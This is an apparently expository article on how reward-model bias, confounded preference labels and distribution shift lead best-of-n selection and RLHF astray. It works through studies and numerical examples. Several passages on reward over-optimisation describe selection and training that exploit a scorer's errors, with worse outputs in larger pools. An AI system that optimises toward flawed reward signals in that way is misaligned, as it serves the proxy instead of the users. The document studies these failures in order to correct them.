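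Suppose 90% of doctors and 20% of other people prefer a technical answer to a question about drug doses. If doctors send 80% of such prompts on the site that collects the labels, the technical answer wins 76% of the votes. On a consumer app where doctors send only 10% of them, it would win 27%. A scorer trained on the site's labels would still pick the technical answer on the app, where most users prefer the other one, and training it on more labels from the site would only increase its confidence in that choice.

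But if the same mix of people keeps sending the prompt, 76% is the right figure and the technical answer is the right choice. This confounding harms selection when the people behind a prompt change, or when the scorer applies a preference learned from one group's prompts to another group's prompts.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the second problem on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Its annotators judged ordinary requests by helpfulness and provocative ones by harmlessness, so the type of prompt reveals the annotator's objective. An extended version by Siththaranjan and colleagues adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary the share of training examples in which the prompt type matched the objective, from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (the original data).

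They trained reward models on 30,000 comparisons, with the annotator's objective as an input. The base model appended the objective to the text's embedding. The adversarial model had a separate output for each objective and was trained with a penalty for encoding the objective in its internal representation of the text. The table shows pair accuracy in per cent.

| Matched share in training | Base, mismatched test | Adversarial, mismatched test | Base, matched test | Adversarial, matched test |
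|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.3 |
| 70% | 58.4 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.6 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 68.4 |

Stronger confounding improved accuracy on matched examples while reducing it on mismatched ones. A developer with only the original data would test on matched examples, see 68.4% accuracy and miss the problem. The adversarial penalty helped only when training included at least some mismatched examples. The models also received each annotator's objective, which developers usually don't know.

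Differences between raters can distort the choice even without confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that averaging over raters amounts to a Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If every pair is compared equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so a Bradley–Terry model scores B highest. When the system has to choose between only A and B, it returns B, although 60% of raters prefer A.

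### Good features that come with other features

A scorer trained on correct labels can still give two features the wrong weights if they nearly always occur together. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the truthfulness and instruction-following ratings in UltraFeedback. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and labelled each pair accordingly. They built training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the differences in the two ratings had correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.

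On new pairs resembling the training data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% at a correlation of 0 to 67.6% at 0.9. It fell further, from 64.5% to 57.8%, on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, so the scorer had to weigh the two qualities against each other. Accuracy on these pairs was 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6, close to UltraFeedback's own 0.63. If the rating differences are normally distributed, such pairs make up half of the training data at a correlation of 0 but only 14% at 0.9.

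Length is the most familiar feature of this kind. Longer answers often contain more information, but annotators may also reward length itself. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) tried to separate the effects of content and length. They took about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer and had GPT-4o-mini produce versions with the same content but a different length. They then used a reference reward model to choose between the original responses and between the rewritten ones. If more than half of the rewrites reversed the model's choice, they counted the pair as length-biased.

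They flagged 47.43% of the pairs. This figure comes from one reward model and from pairs selected because the longer response was preferred, so it doesn't estimate how many human labels are wrong. To repair a flagged pair, they shortened the longer response to the length of the other without changing its meaning, then trained the reward model to prefer the originally shorter response. They also added pairs of equal length in which one response had worse content.

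This training raised one reward model's accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3% on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter response. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Random guessing would score 50% on both tests, so these results show that the training removed the model's length bias, but not that it taught the model to recognise good content. The results were better in reinforcement learning, where using the repaired reward model instead of the original raised the language model's win rate against a fixed rival from 28.45% to 32.55% and cut its answers to a little over half the length. Kim and colleagues did not test best-of-n.

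### Logs that record only what the system showed

Many products collect far more clicks, copies and likes than explicit comparisons. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes a copy occurs only when the user both likes the response and acts on it, so it doesn't count a missing copy as a dislike.

Suppose 60% of users like a code answer and half of those users copy it, while 80% like an explanation and a tenth of those users copy it. Then 30% of users copy the code and 8% copy the explanation. A scorer trained to maximise copies selects the code, even though 20 fewer users in every hundred like it.

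A log also lacks feedback on responses that users never saw. Researchers working on search engines and recommender systems faced this problem earlier. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) corrects for it by dividing each observation by its probability, as outcome weighted learning does. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that training without such weights implicitly assumes users saw every item.

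If a best-of-n system always shows the top-scoring candidate, the other candidates have no chance of being shown, and weighting can't make up for the missing feedback. The developer has to add some randomness. If the system shows a random candidate for 5% of prompts, each of the three lower-ranked candidates in a pool of four has a 1.25% chance of being shown, and feedback on it counts 80 times. The system should also record these probabilities, because probabilities estimated afterwards can miss what drove the selection, as in the simulated routing logs. Even correct exposure weights don't solve the copying problem, because they don't correct for how often satisfied users act.

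### Bias that leaves the choice intact

Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that developers should sometimes prefer biased labels to unbiased ones. Only the sign of the estimated gap between two responses affects which one is chosen, so bias does lasting harm only when it reverses the sign of the average estimate. If biased data are plentiful and unbiased data scarce, the biased estimate may lead to better choices because it is less noisy.

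Suppose the true reward gap between the better response and the worse one is 1. A large set of biased labels gives normally distributed estimates of the gap with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, while a small set of unbiased labels gives normally distributed estimates with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The estimate falls below zero, which leads to choosing the worse response, about 5% of the time with the biased labels and 16% with the unbiased ones. Each wrong choice loses 1, so the expected regrets are about 0.05 and 0.16.

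The table shows how often using each estimate leads to choosing the worse response as the number of labels increases. It includes added biases, one that exaggerates the gap and one that reverses it. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the standard deviation.

| Estimate of the gap | Initial labels | 4 times as many | 16 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased: mean 1, s.d. 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
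| Understated: mean 0.5, s.d. 0.3 | 4.8% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |
| Exaggerated: mean 2, s.d. 1 | 2.3% | 0.003% | under 0.001% |
| Reversed: mean −0.5, s.d. 0.3 | 95.2% | 99.96% | over 99.999% |

The exaggerated estimate has twice the mean squared error of the unbiased one but makes a seventh as many wrong choices. Fernández-Loría and Provost expect this pattern in advertising if confounding is strongest for likely buyers and ads also affect those people most. In the last row, the bias has flipped the sign of the estimate, so the choice is right only when noise flips it back, and with enough data to remove the noise, the choice is always wrong.

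The same labels can contain both bias that changes which response wins and bias that only changes the margin. If annotators add 0.2 to a response's score for every extra 100 words, a response that is better by 0.5 still beats one that is 200 words longer, but its measured lead shrinks to 0.1. It loses by 0.1 to one that is 300 words longer.

Biased data alone cannot show which row of the table applies. But Fernández-Loría and Provost note that evaluating a model usually takes much less data than training one. A developer could train one scorer on a million cheap comparisons and another on a few thousand careful ones, then compare their choices on a separate set of careful labels. If the measured difference in quality has a standard deviation of 1 per prompt, 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.05, which is enough to detect an average advantage of 0.2, even though a single label is weak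 evidence about its own prompt. The bias could still reverse the order on a minority of prompts without the average revealing it.

### Doubly robust preference alignment

Several methods try to correct the data or the model for bias. An early example is *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024), which applied doubly robust policy learning to language models. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, extended this approach from numerical outcomes to pairwise comparisons. They train a language model $\pi$ to maximise its win rate against the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that wrote the training responses.

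Let $\hat g(x,y,y')$ be a preference model's predicted probability that $y$ beats $y'$, and let $z$ be 1 if the annotator preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$ and 0 otherwise. Each comparison contributes

$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2} E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big] + \frac12\left(\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)\big(z - \hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big)$$

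to the estimated win rate. The first term is the plug-in prediction, and the second corrects it by the preference model's error on the observed label. If the new model writes $y_1$ twice as often as the reference model and $y_2$ half as often, and the annotator prefers $y_1$ when $\hat g$ predicted 0.7, the correction is ½ × 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.225.

As with other doubly robust estimates, only one of the two models has to be right, either the preference model or the estimate of the reference model. Xu and colleagues also bound how far the trained language model falls short of the best model in its class, and this bound again depends on the two errors only through their product. Their bounds for the two standard methods each include one error that is not multiplied by the other. This is the reward error for PPO, which trains a language model against a fitted reward, and the reference error for DPO,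 which fits the language model directly to comparisons.

The guarantee requires coverage, which means that the new model is never more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference model to give any response. Best-of-$n$ meets this condition if its candidates come from the reference model, because choosing among $n$ samples can make a response at most $n$ times as likely.

Xu and colleagues checked the estimate on synthetic film reviews, where they knew the true win rate was 0.681. When the preference model and the reference model were both wrong, the error hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons, but getting either one right reduced it substantially. When they trained on summaries of Reddit posts with a misspecified reference model, their method beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5% as judged by GPT-4o. On the Helpful and Harmless data, the version with a Bradley–Terry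 preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and roughly tied with DPO.

Neither form of robustness protects against biased annotators, because the formula assumes $z$ is correct. If annotators favor longer responses, the estimate converges to a win rate that also favors them. In a test on new kinds of prompts, the method only matched the DPO variants designed for flipped labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that using a preference model that accounts for flipped labels would improve it.

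Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply a related correction to the reward model itself in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*. They first train a more flexible auxiliary model to predict preferences. They then take the usual loss, add the loss that the auxiliary model predicts on freshly generated pairs, and subtract the loss it predicts on the labelled pairs. If the developer knows which model wrote the responses, the two extra terms cancel on average, but they still reduce the noise from a limited set of labelled pairs.

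Ye and colleagues prove that this lowers the variance of the fitted reward model when the model's form is wrong, but makes no difference in large samples when the form is right. On the Helpful and Harmless data, judges preferred the resulting responses to those of nine other methods in 53% to 98% of comparisons. Because the extra terms cancel, with unlimited data the fitted reward model would be the same as before. The scorer that used only length would still learn a negative weight and return the wrong response, though it would need fewer labels to do so.

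### Lower bounds on the true reward

Ishikawa and Tamano address recorded rewards that overstate the true reward, an error that doubly robust methods don't correct. Their method, reward-certified outcome weighted learning, requires a certificate $U$, an upper bound on how far the recorded reward $R$ exceeds the true one, so the true reward is at least $R - U$. The method replaces each reward with this lower bound, or with zero if the bound is negative, and trains the rule by weighted classification as before.

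Suppose a confident answer has a rating of 0.80 that may be up to 0.25 too high, and a plain answer has a rating of 0.75 that may be up to 0.05 too high. Subtracting these maximum errors, called certificates, gives lower bounds of 0.55 and 0.70, so the method chooses the plain answer. If both certificates were 0.20, the bounds would be 0.60 and 0.55, and the method would choose the confident answer, just as it would from the ratings alone. Certificates help only when the more overrated option has a certificate larger by enough to change the choice. They can also cause a mistake, for example if the true qualities are 0.80 for the confident answer and 0.70 for the plain one. If the certificates are very loose, most of the lower bounds are near zero and the method can learn little from them.

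The guarantee requires a valid certificate, besides the usual conditions on how patients got their treatments, and a developer who has to learn the certificate needs separate data for it. In the simulations, Ishikawa and Tamano gave the method the correct certificate. The method did about as well as the best standard ones when the overstatement did not depend on the treatment. It had lower regret than the standard methods, including those trained on the same lower bounds, when the overstatement was concentrated on particular treatments and vulnerable patients.

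Their test on real data used a randomised trial of electronic alerts for acute kidney injury. The reward gave weights of 0.60 to survival, 0.25 to avoiding dialysis and 0.15 to avoiding progression of the injury, and the certificate allowed for disagreement about these weights. A patient who survived without dialysis but whose injury progressed has a reward of 0.85, or 0.80 under the least favourable weights, which give 0.20 to avoiding progression.

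| Rule | Certified value | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0.905 | 0% |
| Reward-certified learning | 0.904 | 49.8% |
| Same method without the certificate | 0.904 | 50.9% |
| Plug-in regression on certified rewards | 0.904 | 50.0% |
| Plug-in regression on original rewards | 0.903 | 50.0% |
| Always alert | 0.900 | 100% |

The standard errors are about 0.001. A rule that needs no data performed best, and the certificate made no visible difference to the direct method's results. The direct method also did not beat a plug-in regression on the same rewards. The test also concerned disagreement about values, with no known bias in the recorded outcomes, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from its simulations.

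### Hidden causes and their proxies

Sometimes nobody has recorded the trait that confounds the data or can bound its effect. For example, a doctor may give higher doses to patients who look frail, without noting why. Proximal causal inference uses two kinds of recorded proxy for the hidden trait, one related to the treatment and the other to the outcome. It fits a bridge function $h$ of the dose, the outcome proxy and the patient's characteristics, so that the average error is zero for every combination of dose, treatment proxy and characteristics. Averaging $h$ over the outcome proxy gives the expected outcome at each dose.

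The proxies must satisfy strict conditions. The treatment proxy must not affect the outcome except through the dose and the hidden trait, and neither the dose nor the treatment proxy can affect the outcome proxy. The proxies must also contain enough information to distinguish the effects of different levels of the hidden trait, a condition called completeness. Patients at every level of the trait need some chance of receiving every dose, and a suitable bridge function must exist.

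In *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection*, Garriga, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026) adapt this method to choosing a treatment. They fit a bridge, find the dose that looks best for each patient, then refit with more weight on observations near that dose. Observations at other doses keep some weight in case the first guess was wrong. They prove that the weighted loss bounds the regret, but the bound includes a term that does not shrink with more data. With unlimited data and a correct model, weighted and unweighted fitting have the same target, so the weights can help only when data are limited or the model is regularised or misspecified.

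Garriga and colleagues tested five versions of four fitting methods on synthetic data and on data built from cancer patients' gene expression. The weights generally reduced regret but made little difference to the average error over all doses, as the theory of direct training would predict. Methods that ignored the proxies did consistently worse, and their regret rose sharply as the confounding grew stronger. When the researchers removed information from the proxies, every method tended to do worse, though the weighted versions kept an advantage.

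These experiments use doses on a continuous scale, which are much simpler than texts. For preference data, the hidden trait would often be the annotator's objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose inferring this objective by asking annotators to briefly explain their choices or by using their past interactions. These might serve as proxies, but an explanation written after the choice can depend on the texts the annotator saw, which would violate the condition on the outcome proxy.

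## Changes in prompts, candidates and the number of candidates

A scorer trained on accurate labels can still choose badly if the mix of prompts or the language model writing the candidates differs from training, or if it has to choose from more candidates than in training. When the model class is restricted, a direct fit depends heavily on the mix of prompts, because that mix determines which mistakes add least to the training loss.

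### A different mix of prompts

Suppose there are three equally common types of prompt, $x$ = 0, 1 and 2. Response A beats response B by 2 on type 0 and by 3.5 on type 2, but loses by 2.5 on type 1. A straight line in $x$ changes sign at most once, so every linear rule gets at least one type wrong. The direct approach minimizes average regret by choosing A only at $x = 2$, which loses 2 on type 0, for an average of 0.67. Least squares gives the line $0.25 + 0.75x$, which is positive for all three types. The system then always returns A and loses 2.5 on type 1, for an average of 0.83.

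Now let one type become twice as common as each of the others, while the developer keeps using the rules fitted to the old mix:

| Rule | Equal mix | Type 0 doubles | Type 1 doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (A only at $x = 2$) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Least squares (always A) | 0.83 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Correct outcome model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When type 0 prompts double in frequency, the direct rule makes its mistake on half of all prompts and falls behind least squares. When type 1 prompts double instead, the direct rule's lead grows. The direct rule stays ahead as long as type 0 is less than 1.25 times as common as type 1, so least squares does better in the middle column only because type 0 happened to be the type that doubled.

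The correct outcome model in the last row is the curve $2 - 9.75x + 5.25x^2$, which passes through all three leads, so it gives the right choice for any mix. A direct fit would also give the right choices when the mix changes if its class contained the best rule, because the best response to one prompt does not depend on how common other prompts are. With limited data, the correct outcome model still has an advantage, because labels on common prompts also improve its predictions for rare ones. None of this holds if people start to want different things from the same prompt, because the old labels are then wrong for the new users.

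A developer who knows the new mix can refit the rule by weighting the old labels. If type 0 doubles, its labels get a weight of 1.5 and the others 0.75. The direct approach then switches to always choosing A, which is the best linear rule for the new mix. Weighting reduces precision somewhat. By the usual formula, the effective sample size here is 89% of the original number of labels. If a type grew from 1% of prompts to 50%, it would be only 4%.

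Weighting doesn't fix a misspecified outcome model. If type 1 doubles, weighted least squares gives the line $-0.625 + 0.75x$, which chooses B at type 0 and A at the other two. Its regret is 1.75, worse than the old line's 1.25 and the 1.31 from tossing a coin.

### The winner's score is too high

Suppose all the candidates in a pool are equally good and the scorer adds an independent normal error to each one's true quality. The system then returns the candidate with the largest error. On average, the winner's score overstates its quality by 1.03 standard deviations in a pool of 4, 1.77 in a pool of 16 and 2.51 in a pool of 100. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. It does no harm to the choice here, because the candidates are equally good, but a developer who used the winners' scores to measure quality would wrongly conclude that quality improves as the pool grows.

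If the candidates also differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. When quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores 1.46 above average in a pool of 4 and 3.55 above average in a pool of 100, and half of each lead is true quality. Under these assumptions, a larger pool always gives a better response on average, although the winner's score also exceeds its true quality by more.

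The winner's curse is hard to remove by improving the model. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) reviewed 55 *Management Science* papers in which researchers fit a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported the gain. In 53 of them, the researchers also estimated the gain with a model, and in 35 of the 53 it was the same fitted model they had used to choose the decisions. The most common defence was that the model predicted accurately.

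Bastani and colleagues give an example in which an accurate model fails completely. Applied to responses, suppose quality rises in proportion to length until a response reaches 99% of the length limit, then falls steeply to zero at the limit because the system cuts off unfinished answers. If the training responses are spread evenly over all lengths, a straight line through the origin explains 96% of the variance in quality. It predicts the highest quality at the limit, 0.995 on a scale where the best possible is 1, but the true quality there is 0. Fitting a second line to separate data for the evaluation doesn't help, because that line makes the same error at the limit.

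In their second example, the model class includes the true quality function. Quality depends only on a feature $x$ of the prompt, with coefficient $b$, but nearly every response in the data has the same format, so the data provide little evidence about whether $x$ matters for all responses or only for those in that format. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. If $x$ has a standard normal distribution, the fitted model predicts a gain of about $0.2b$ from matching the format to the prompt, although the true gain is zero.

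They then simulated assigning refugees to 43 places, with data built so that no feasible assignment could raise expected employment. Estimates from the fitted models still showed gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range that earlier studies of refugee matching had reported from real data. The simulation does not prove that those earlier gains were false, and one of the research groups has since estimated gains without relying on an outcome model.

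*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) shows the same gap in a randomised trial of 22 text messages encouraging people to get a flu vaccine. A random forest predicted that sending each patient their best message would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. Weighting the recorded outcomes of held-out patients gave an estimated increase of 3.5%, which was not statistically significant.

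Best-of-n is easier to evaluate than either of these policies because annotators can rate any response the system returns. With either a plug-in or a direct scorer, a developer should therefore have annotators rate a fresh sample of the selected responses and ignore the scores the scorer gave them.

### When more candidates give a worse answer

Larger pools can lower the true quality of the selected response when a scorer's errors are largest on unusual responses. For example, suppose one scorer orders responses perfectly, except that it gives the worst 1% the highest scores, while another has a normally distributed error on every response, with the same standard deviation as quality. The first orders 98% of random pairs correctly and the second 75%. The table gives the chance that the selected response is better than a single random draw.

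| Scorer | Pool of 4 | Pool of 16 | Pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare large errors | 77% | 80% | 37% |
| Noise on every response | 71% | 83% | 92% |

The chance that a pool contains at least one of the overrated responses is 4% for 4 candidates, 15% for 16 and 63% for 100. A developer who compared the scorers by pair accuracy, or by regret in pools of four, would choose the one with rare errors, which is the wrong scorer for pools of 100. For a direct loss, the pool size is part of the training target, so increasing it later creates a distribution shift even if the prompts and the generator stay the same.

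Researchers call this decline reward over-optimisation. In a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the reward used for optimisation kept rising while scores from a stronger reward model rose and then fell.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline for best-of-n. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, generated up to 512 answers to each problem, and a public reward model selected one. They also tested a penalty for unusual answers. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the generator, and based the penalty on this network's error, which tends to be small on answers like those and large on others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on BigBench-Hard, a mixture of reasoning tasks.

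| Selection by | GSM8K, best pool size | GSM8K, 512 answers | BigBench-Hard, best pool size | BigBench-Hard, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on BigBench-Hard even though Yu and colleagues had trained the second network only on GSM8K problems. But ignoring the reward and returning the most ordinary answer worked better than any use of the reward model. The reward model evidently scored BigBench-Hard answers inaccurately, and a penalty can only reduce the resulting errors.

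The method needs no new labels, but the developer has to train the second network on the generator's answers and run it on every candidate. The developer also has to choose the weight of the penalty. In a separate test on GSM8K with 512 answers, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.8 raised accuracy from 72.5% to 81.0%. But a heavy penalty could cause the method to reject an answer that is unusual because it is better than the rest, although that was not the main effect on these tasks.

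### How regret grows with the pool

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block prove how quickly a scorer's errors can add up. They measure the scorer on random pairs of responses from the generator. A pair counts as 1 if the scorer reverses the true order, as ½ if either the scores or the true qualities tie, but not both, and as 0 otherwise. The average is the pairwise error $\varepsilon$, which equals one minus the pair accuracy when there are no ties.

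Regret here is the win rate of a comparator $\pi^*$ minus the win rate of best-of-$N$, both measured against a single draw from the generator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Up to a constant factor, it is at most

$$N\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)},$$

where

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\max\left(0,\ \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - M\right)\right].$$

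The first term grows with the size of the pool, because choosing among $N$ samples can make a badly scored response up to $N$ times as likely. The second term is the loss from having too few candidates to match the comparator. If the comparator draws only from the best 10% of responses, it produces each of them 10 times as often as the generator. The second term is then 0.5 at $M = 5$ and zero for $M \ge 10$.

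The best pool size balances the two terms. For the scorer with rare large errors, the win rate peaks at about 82% with 9 or 10 candidates. Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound for every method that selects from the generator's samples using the same scorer. Best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, so other selection rules can't do much better in the worst case.

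This conclusion depends on measuring quality by win rate. In 2025, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n is suboptimal for average reward when the scorer is measured by squared error. If a system returns a dangerous answer to one prompt in a thousand, those answers lower its win rate by at most 0.001, however much harm they do. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in average reward, so a developer who cares about rare harms should not rely on this bound.

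*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound that grows with the scorer's largest error on any response. It also analyses soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with softmax probabilities. This method has a tighter bound when the scorer is over-optimised, but the random choice loses some quality when the scorer is accurate.

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler form of random choice. The system draws $N$ candidates, keeps the top $N/M$ by score and returns one of those at random. The regret is then at most of order

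$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + M\varepsilon + \frac1N.$$

Now $N$ appears only in a term that shrinks as $N$ grows, so extra candidates no longer weaken the guarantee. With the scorer that makes rare large errors, a pool of 100 and $M = 10$, the system picks at random from the top ten responses, of which one on average is overrated. It wins about 86% of the time, compared with 37% for ordinary best-of-100. With a perfect scorer, the same rule would win 95% of the time, compared with 99% for ordinary best-of-100. The developer still has to tune $M$. Reaching 86% also takes ten times as many candidates as ordinary best-of-10, which wins 82% of the time.

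### A new generator

Developers often replace the language model that writes the candidates but keep the old reward model. The pairwise error measured on the old generator's responses may then be a poor estimate of the error on the new generator's responses. If the new generator is at most $L$ times as likely as the old one to write any given response, the pairwise error can grow by a factor of up to $L^2$, since both responses in a pair come from the new generator.

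Suppose the overrated responses make up 5% of the new generator's output instead of 1%. A pool of 16 then contains at least one of them 56% of the time instead of 15%. With the old generator, the pool would need about 82 responses to reach 56%. Reinforcement learning against a reward model can cause such an increase, because it makes highly scored responses more common whether or not they are good. The same reward model is therefore poorly suited to selecting among the trained generator's responses.

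Improving the generator can also make selection harder. Suppose the scorer's error on each response is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the quality of the old generator's responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 2, the scorer orders 85% of pairs correctly and best-of-n achieves 89% of the gain from perfect selection. If the new generator's responses are all good, with a standard deviation of only 0.5, those figures fall to 65% and 45%, even though the scorer's errors have not grown. In a pool of 16, average regret rises from 0.37 to 0.49.

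Direct losses may be more sensitive than prediction losses to a change of generator. Suppose the training pools contained a type of bad response that scored 5 points below the best one. With two candidates and a temperature of 1, the softmax gives the bad response a probability of 0.7%, so softmax-weighted regret barely changes its score. SPO+ stops changing its score once it trails by the required margin, while squared error keeps adjusting the score until it matches the rating. If a weaker or cheaper generator then writes mostly responses of this type, the choice depends on scores that a direct loss barely trained. This inference from the gradients needs to be tested by training scorers with both kinds of loss and then changing the generator. Mixing candidates from several generators in the training pools should reduce the risk for both kinds of loss.

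### Retraining on fresh candidates

The most thorough remedy is to collect new labels. The developer samples pools from the current generator at the size the system will use, has annotators label some of the responses, and refits the scorer. Labels help most on responses that the current scorer would select. If the scorer overrates 1% of responses, and scores these above all others, then 1,000 randomly chosen responses include about 10 overrated ones, while the top-scored responses from 1,000 pools of 100 include about 630. Annotators should still label some ordinary responses, so that the refitted scorer can rank the top-scored responses against them.

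Finding those winners requires generating and scoring 100,000 responses. One round may not be enough, because once the developer has corrected one kind of error, the system will start to return responses with the next largest error. A direct loss can be even more expensive. If it needs a rating for every candidate, annotators have to rate 100,000 responses for 1,000 pools of 100, whereas judging one pair from each pool takes only 1,000 comparisons. The pairs contain far less information, but a developer with a fixed budget could collect them for many more prompts.

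Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) observe in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that methods that improve the reward model typically need more data, more models or more training stages. They instead propose changing the training objective when the developer knows the scores may be wrong but not in which direction.

### Hedging against an unknown change

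Suppose the developer in the example with three types of prompt knows only that each type will make up at least a quarter of future prompts. The rule that chooses A only at $x = 2$ could then have an average regret of up to 1.00, and always choosing A could have up to 1.25. A system can hedge by picking between these two rules at random for each prompt, using the always-A rule with probability 4/9. Its expected regret is 1.11 on each of types 0 and 1 and zero on type 2, so its average regret can't exceed 0.83. If the mix of prompts stays the same, its average regret is 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the rule that chooses A only at $x = 2$.

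Wang and colleagues hedge against errors in the scores in a similar way. For each prompt, they consider every set of rewards whose total absolute difference from the reward model's scores is at most a budget $\delta$. Their method, distributionally robust regret optimisation, minimises the largest regret that any of these rewards could produce.

If two responses have scores of 1.0 and 0.8 and the error budget is 1, always returning the first risks a regret of 0.8, because the second could really be worth 1.8. Returning the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time limits the regret to 0.48, but would lose 0.08 on average if the scores were right. With a budget of 0.2 or less, the method always returns the first response, since no allowed error could put the second ahead.

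Older robust methods maximise the worst possible reward instead of minimising the worst possible regret. In this example, they would choose either response with equal probability, ignoring the reward model's ranking. Wang and colleagues also compared the methods in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, against one reward model and measured the improvement with another that was not used in the training updates. The best improvement during training was 1.43 for robust regret, 0.79 for worst-case reward, 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, a related method that compares responses to the same prompt.

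The hedge adds little computation to ordinary reinforcement learning, but the developer has to set the budget. Wang and colleagues set its starting value by comparing the reward model with a stronger one, and they also used a stronger one to tune the other settings. A developer who has a stronger reward model could also use it to select responses, if running it on every candidate doesn't take too much compute. Wang and colleagues trained a generator and did not test best-of-n, so their results don't show how much a similar hedge would help when choosing from a pool.

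Robust treatment rules can also limit risk by staying close to past practice. In the trial of flu messages, Bastani and colleagues start from the trial's probability of assigning each message and shift probability towards the messages with better predicted results. The shift is largest where the predicted difference is large and the outcomes are not too noisy. One such rule had an estimated gain of 3.5%, the same as sending every patient the message with the best prediction, but only the first gain was statistically significant at the 95% level. A more cautious rule had about half the gain, which was significant at the 99% level.

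Confidence is higher for the cautious rules because they often agree with what the trial did, so more of the recorded outcomes can be used to evaluate them and the estimates are less noisy. But the clinic gives up some of the expected improvement, has to keep assigning some messages at random, and needs to know the original probabilities. The significance test covers only patients like those in the trial, so a clinic whose patients change would have to test the rule again.

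## Harm classifiers that must also decide whether to release anything

Best-of-n always returns one of its candidates, even when all of them are unfit to show. A system with a harm classifier usually has to pick the least harmful candidate, decide whether to release it or refuse the request, and choose which prompts to send to human reviewers, who can't read them all. Razin and colleagues proved that the order of the scores within a prompt is sufficient for best-of-n, but only the first of these three decisions can rely on that order alone.

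### Two pools with the same scores

Suppose a risky pool contains two responses with harm probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40, and a mild pool contains two with 0.01 and 0.02. A scorer trained only to choose the less harmful response may give it a 1 and the other a 0 in both pools. Its regret is zero because it chooses correctly each time.

Now suppose a released answer is worth 1 to the user, harm subtracts 20, and a refusal is worth 0. Releasing a response with harm probability $p$ has an expected value of $1 - 20p$, which is positive only if $p$ is below 0.05. The best candidate is worth −5 in the risky pool and 0.8 in the mild pool, so the system should refuse in the first case and release in the second. But a threshold on the scores makes the same decision for both pools. Releasing both times averages −2.1 per prompt and refusing both times averages 0, while releasing only the mild pool's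 best candidate would average 0.4.

Deciding which prompts to send to human review also requires the probabilities. A reviewer who is always right releases the safe answers and stops the harmful ones, so a reviewed prompt is worth $1 - p$ on average. The gain from review is $1 - p$ minus the value of the best decision without review.

| Harm probability of the best candidate | Best decision without review | Value without review | Gain from review |
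|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Release | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | Either | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | Refuse | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | Refuse | 0 | 0.10 |

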